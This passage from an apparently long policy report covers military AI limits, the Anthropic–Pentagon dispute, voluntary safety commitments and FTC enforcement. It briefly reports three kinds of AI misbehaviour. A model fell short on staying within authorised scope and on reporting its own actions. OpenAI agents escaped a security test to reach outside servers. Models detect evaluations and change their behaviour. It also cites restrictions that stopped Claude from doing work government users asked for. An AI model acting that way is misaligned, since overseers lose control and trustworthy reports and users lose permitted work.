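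The accidents show that human control was weak in those cases, but they are poorer evidence that governments came to regard weak control as acceptable. Directive 3000.09 is more useful evidence of that. In 2012, two years before the talks in Geneva began, it exempted supervised defensive systems from the senior review. This made an existing military practice into policy and treated it as uncontroversial. The sequence fits the argument of Bode and Huelss, but the drafters may simply have thought it sensible to let a ship shoot down a missile.

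International lawyers object that practice alone does not create customary international law. States must also follow the practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it, a condition called *opinio juris*, which the International Court of Justice applied in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases in 1969. A captain who sets a ship's guns to automatic because a missile is seconds away is acting out of necessity, and a court cannot infer from that what the captain's government thinks the law is. Much of the practice is also secret, so other governments cannot accept it or protest.

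The objection refutes any claim that air defence has already made law. Bode and Huelss do not need that claim, because they define a norm as a shared sense of what is appropriate, which can shape what negotiators propose without binding anyone. They have more trouble showing how far the norm extends. Shooting at missiles is an easy case, since the target is an object and the alternative is often to be hit. Governments that accept it may still reject software that selects people as targets, which the US exemption does not cover.

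### Anthropic's two contract limits

For most of the few years that militaries have used large language models, the most specific limits on one of the main models, Claude, came from its supplier, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

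Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

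In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

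Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause general policy in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026. According to Rosen, he gave the department 180 days to put this language into its AI contracts and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Directive 3000.09 is not law, so a supplier that agrees to any lawful use has no contractual protection if the Pentagon waives or rewrites the directive. The supplier also has no contractual protection against surveillance that new technology makes possible and statutes do not yet restrict.

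The department's reasons were mainly about command. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer (2026) later defended that view for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may refuse the government's business, but that an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

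At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

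### The removal order and its exemptions

On 27 February President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page assessment on 2 March, and the formal finding is dated 3 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth used two statutes. One (10 U.S.C. 3252) lets the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The other (41 U.S.C. 4713) comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security.

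The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the instructions for removal in a memo dated 6 March (5 March according to the California court). Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Pentagon units had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the same 180-day deadline.

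Davies also allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". A unit could apply only for mission-critical work that directly supports national security operations, only where "no viable alternative exists", and only with a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. This test is stricter than the one in OMB's memo for civilian agencies, which requires only an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations for a waiver. Davies's memo had no comparable provision for public disclosure. Outsiders learned of the exemptions because reporters obtained the memo. The Pentagon confirmed it but declined to comment further.

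The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. Tampering would do the most harm in mission-critical work, yet only that work qualifies for an exemption. Davies's order of removal partly addresses this by taking Claude out of nuclear and missile defence systems first. The plan for reducing risk may address more of it.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He told Reuters that contractors can rarely certify that a company is gone from their entire supply chain, because their software might contain open-source code that came from Anthropic.

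### Mythos at the National Security Agency

A month after the removal memo, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to about 40 organisations. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications. It cited two sources, one of whom said that use of the model was also spreading within the department. Meanwhile, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. On 17 April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss how the government might use Mythos, and both sides called the meeting productive.

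Hardware reportedly explains the NSA's access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises a New York Times report, intelligence agencies lack enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. Wiles personally approved the arrangement. Neither outlet mentions an exemption under the March memo, so the approval seems to have bypassed the procedure Davies had set up a few weeks earlier.

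The terms were closer to Anthropic's position than to the Pentagon's. The contract then being finalised barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" language. The White House wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies. The White House also approved $9 billion for new chips to end the shortage, though Congress still had to authorise the money.

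The access did not hold. On 23 June DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that some of the agency had lost the newer version of the model. (Earlier that month Anthropic had suspended its top models after a separate export-control order.)

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each statute has its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then removed the labels and allowed officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively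 contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

The final rulings also conflict. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's action by two votes to one on 25 September.

| Question | Judge Lin, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic pose a risk the statute covers? | No. Congress aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic openly insisted on contract terms | Yes. The department reasonably feared that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work |
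| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. It made an example of the company for criticising it in public | No. It acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. Agencies acted before it had notice or a chance to reply | Yes. It had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Outcome | The designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic are unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

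Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not explain, as required, which milder measures he had considered. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

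The judges disagreed most about trust. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic presented evidence that it had no access to deployed models, he discussed only the risk that a future update might contain hidden changes. Lin was not persuaded by this argument either, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and because the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

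The majority in Washington counted the technology's opacity in the government's favour. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found that the department "reasonably feared" manipulation, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

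The majority also gave more weight than Lin did to past problems with the government's use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges cited built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had examined one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. On the overseas operation, she found that an Anthropic executive had asked a question, that nobody had tried to stop the use, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection.

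Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what might count as such a risk. That worry is reasonable, because if an unpredictable model and a strained negotiation are enough for that finding, the Pentagon could reach it about most AI suppliers that hold out for terms it dislikes. The majority would answer that this is a judgment for the president and the secretary of war, who are responsible for the armed forces.

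Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

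### Whether dependence drove the exceptions

How quickly agencies gave up Claude is the best evidence that their dependence on it mattered. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the president's post, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. Both had other chatbots. The Pentagon, which reportedly relied heavily on Claude in its war with Iran, got six months to stop using it and then a way to apply for more time.

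Size explains some of that difference, since any large organisation with thousands of contractors would need time to remove a product. The NSA's case is stronger, because the reported chip shortage left it without a substitute that would run on its classified networks. If the report is right, the agency came close to meeting Davies's test of having no viable alternative. However, the report is a single, anonymously sourced account, and the government had no reason to publicise a weaker motive. Axios also reported that some officials wanted the fight to end so they could use the best tools, which is a preference rather than a necessity.

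There is no public count of the exemptions the Pentagon granted under the March memo, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flurry Turner expected took place. In civilian government, Claude stayed in use mainly because of Lin's March order, not because of exemptions. The order applied equally to agencies that needed the model and agencies that did not.

Lin treated the government's talks about Mythos as a sign that its fear was not genuine. An exemption alone would not show that, because a careful buyer who distrusts a supplier may still keep a product for a while where nothing else works, with a plan to limit the damage. It is harder to explain why the NSA took on a new and more powerful model from the same company after the finding. Most likely, the parts of the government that most urgently needed the model judged the risk to be lower than other parts did.

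### Who set the limits

Congress has set few of the limits on military AI. Rosen finds that existing law leaves significant gaps on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress has used the annual defence authorisation act mostly to ask for information. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These duties help Congress notice changes but do not prevent them. Congress has more direct power through its control of money, as the request for chips shows.

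The Pentagon set the limits on its own weapons and can waive them. Anthropic's two limits were narrower and firmer, and they held for about two years, until the Pentagon decided that it would not accept them. It could have ignored the contract without Anthropic detecting it, but instead it demanded new terms and, when it failed to get them, removed the product. That suggests the contract's wording mattered to both sides, although neither could check in practice whether it was followed.

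There are serious arguments against leaving such limits to a supplier. Nobody elected Anthropic, its contracts are not public, and a competitor can offer to drop any limit it insists on. Hegseth made that last point to Amodei directly, and the department was concluding an agreement with OpenAI at the height of the dispute. The best argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows how its model fails, and that its refusal may be the only outside check while the law does not address the issue, though the supplier can lose that check in a single negotiation.

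OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but still negotiated safeguards. The reported safeguards Rosen lists are restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, cloud-only deployment, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers working inside the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater". If the reports are accurate, the department was willing to accept limits on the same two subjects as long as the contract also confirmed its own authority. The contract is not public, and Congress had no part in negotiating it.

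## Voluntary company commitments and whether they are kept

Anthropic's two limits on military use were contract terms, so the Pentagon had to negotiate with the company before the Pentagon could drop them. A voluntary commitment is not an agreement with another party, so the company can change it alone.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on generative AI. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the three-page document, the companies promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft, and earn public trust through reporting and research.

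The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). It's hard to say when that condition is met, because state laws that now require large developers to publish safety frameworks cover some of the same issues but not, for example, the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left the commitments in place.

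The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those the industry had already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this let a company behind the leaders keep releasing models that the commitments never covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The main promise was to publish a *safety framework*, a document that says which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company would also set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop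 or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 and an updated one from Google DeepMind. Several companies therefore kept their promise to publish, which is the easiest part of the commitments to check.

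### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to check the harder parts of the White House commitments. The text gives no criteria for success, so they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

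They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

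| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges, training and public understanding | 3 | 35% |
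| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. Palantir's score could account for the difference, since it is zero in their text and full marks in their detailed tables. With the scores behind the lower average, 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The overall average is about 53 per cent either way.

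The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, had the six highest scores. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway.

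### Why a zero may mean silence

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights but say little about how, since describing the defences would help a thief. It might also be unable to reveal what it has told a government in confidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with government, because they had publicly known testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

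Some promises barely applied to the companies that made them. For example, the White House asked companies that mostly build on other companies' models to protect model weights to the same standard as OpenAI.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Eight of the 16 got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be 50 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

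Still, the silence counts somewhat against the companies. Each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without weakening their defences. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend commitments that specify what evidence would show completion, fit each company's role, and come with a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The White House followed some of this advice in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

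The scores stop just before most of the Seoul frameworks appeared. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is more recent, but it rates ways of governing AI rather than individual companies, so it does not update the 53 per cent figure. It compares the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the AI Act and US regulation of medical devices. Rost calls the commitments the weakest design of the six, but also the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems.

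### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before many companies promised similar documents at the Seoul summit. Under the policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

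*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. The policy's own wording was less direct. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outruns the safety procedures.

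On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

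The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive, speaking to TIME, questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

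Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in certain circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise by withdrawing its pause commitment, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change before reaching the higher levels. No publicly known model had triggered a pause that the company then refused to carry out. But people valued the commitment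 because it would hold even when it was hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it once it could see that difficulty coming.

Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It says it decided against defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, because that would defeat the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found a loose definition much harder to spot than a deleted commitment. They still have a lot to track, since the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

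Competition has undone other promises. After employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone would be better off if all companies kept strong safety practices, but each gains by cutting corners while the others don't. Anthropic had hoped competition would instead produce a "race to the top", and this partly happened when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But publishing a framework is easy, while a company that stops training as its rivals continue could lose its place in the market.

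### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

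According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. Both matter for a model that works with little supervision, because the user relies on its account of what it did.

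This was the second delay in two months. In August OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra over concerns about the model's hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model specifically because of such concerns.

So a company's own standard can lead it to give up a product launch weeks away, even when no outsider can enforce the standard. It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to the standard, because OpenAI was already under pressure. Its agents had broken out of a security test in July and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida had sued it in June, and a federal consumer-protection probe had begun over the summer. Releasing a model known to be worse at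 staying within its authority would have been a legal and commercial risk as well as a breach of company standards.

OpenAI also gave up less than Anthropic had promised to. It withheld one version of a model, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have required it to stop training until its safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI also had an easier question to answer, because it is fairly clear whether a model does worse than the last one on the same test, while Anthropic had struggled to tell whether its models could really help someone build a weapon. But a comparison with the previous model can't show that the previous model was safe.

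### Can a company be held to its own standard?

A company that writes its own standard, runs the tests and interprets the results can always find that it has complied. Rost gives a reason to think such a company is not accountable in any useful sense. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, he says accountability requires that outsiders can see what the company did, that a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that the same body can impose consequences.

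He judges that US regulation of AI medical devices meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of adverse events, its advisory committees and Congress can demand explanations, and the agency can order recalls. With a voluntary commitment, the company supplies most of the information, no official body hears its explanation, and the consequences depend on public reaction. The ratings are one analyst's, but they are easy to check against what the FDA does.

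Wang and colleagues found companies interpreting their commitments loosely. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers read that promise as requiring more than public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

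Better disclosure would help with cases like these. It would help less when a model detects that it is being evaluated and adjusts its behaviour, which Rost notes recent models can do. A company could then publish every result honestly and still mislead the public, because it would itself be mistaken about how the model behaves outside the tests.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a similar objection to the voluntary federal reviews under Executive Order 14409. A review lets government and industry exchange information, but accountability also needs standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with promises. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in recommending independent schemes, but the distinction between review and accountability is sound.

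Anthropic's use of outside reviewers partly addresses the objection. The reviewers are supposed to be free of major conflicts of interest, see a report with few or no redactions, and publish their criticism. But Anthropic appoints them and decides what to do about their findings. When it announced the arrangement, none of its models required a review yet, although it was already running pilots.

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a way to find out what works before the law requires it. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal aviation rules. He contrasts this with the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed the clean-energy projects that an environmental law ought to favour. He argues that lawmakers who wait for a voluntary trial are less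 likely to pass a law that backfires.

Anthropic's two and a half years under its first policy partly support him. The company learned that it could implement its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, at reasonable cost. These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company also learned that capability thresholds are hard to apply, which is useful to anyone drafting a law around them. But these lessons come from the company's own account and are mostly about feasibility. They do not establish how much the classifiers reduced the risk.

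Wildeford himself doubts that the aviation route will be fast or safe enough for AI, since airlines had decades to follow it. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Learning this way requires a failure that people can survive and recognise in time. People who expect AI failures to be small and visible can reasonably let companies experiment for longer, while those who expect a sudden catastrophe have reason to want binding limits earlier, even badly drafted ones.

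### How a promise gains legal force

US consumer-protection law can apply to a company's promise even when no AI law covers it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A voluntary safety promise is a representation, so the FTC can compare it with what the company did.

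Suppose a company advertises that it tests every model for hacking abilities before release, sells subscriptions to businesses that worry about hacking, and then skips the test. The claim is specific and false, and buyers probably relied on it, so the FTC would have a good case. The case would be much weaker if the company had said only that it "empowers" its safety team, because nobody could show that this was untrue. It would also be weaker if the promise were about the security of model weights, since few people choose a chatbot for that reason, so the promise might not be material. And if the company had announced beforehand that it would end the tests, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, later customers could hardly say that it had misled them.

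A company's first FTC case over a broken promise typically ends in an order that tells the company what it must do. After the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company accepted such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. In this way a voluntary promise can become a binding requirement that an outside body enforces, though only for that company.

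The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what products can do. It acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", over unsubstantiated claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the agency has taken a "dual approach" since President Trump's first AI order of 2025, cutting back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing false statements about them.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on a new kind of deception, in which a company secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological reasons. FTC staff based it on the "explicit and implicit representations" that companies make about how well their systems work. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that often opposes regulation, replied that the agency may have no viable case against the major providers because they have not made the necessary promises. A case over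 a broken safety commitment would also require such a promise, but the companies have said much more about safety.

The agency then turned to safety, and on 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator would need both kinds to compare what a company said with what it did. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed it is investigating possible consumer-protection violations.

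On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before possible litigation, and they do not establish that any company broke the law.

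Anthropic had also warned investors that it would probably keep attracting a disproportionate share of government scrutiny, a reasonable fear after its fight with the Pentagon. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had rebuked Anthropic a week before the subpoenas. When only a regulator can enforce a promise, some companies may therefore be held to it more strictly than others.

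States have their own deception laws. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, Arkansas and seven other states each sued OpenAI. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that accuses the company of selling ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm and given bad medical advice. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages. Shortly before, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

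Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, which is ordinary for such a law, but its other requests go much further. It asks the court to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. Granting the request for monitors would give outsiders the power to judge OpenAI's safeguards, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments did. But the complaint rests on what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT. Controlling a company's research because of a misleading sales claim would be a large step, and a court may well refuse to take it.

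Promises can also matter in negligence cases, where someone harmed by a product argues that its maker was careless. Wildeford points out that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. If most leading developers test for a danger because they promised to, a developer that skips the test becomes easier to sue, even if it never promised to test.

Legal risk may discourage companies from promising much. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients after the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A cautious lawyer would prefer a goal to a commitment, and a phrase like "protect children" to a number that someone could check. Wang and colleagues want promises precise enough to verify,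 but such promises also make a company easier to sue.

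## Agreements to test models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit in Wang and colleagues' scoring for their government testing agreements. These were an early form of *pre-release testing*, in which a government body evaluates an AI model before the company offers it to the public. At first, the two companies' agreements were with a small office in a standards agency. Less than two years later, an executive order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models the government should see before release, although companies could still decline to show them.

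### More than 40 evaluations before any order

The testing centre that signed the agreements is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first two agreements to August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The first two agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. No law required either company to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include other leading developers.

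The agreements outlasted the change of president. CAISI renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that companies had not yet released. (Meta came under pressure to follow in June.)

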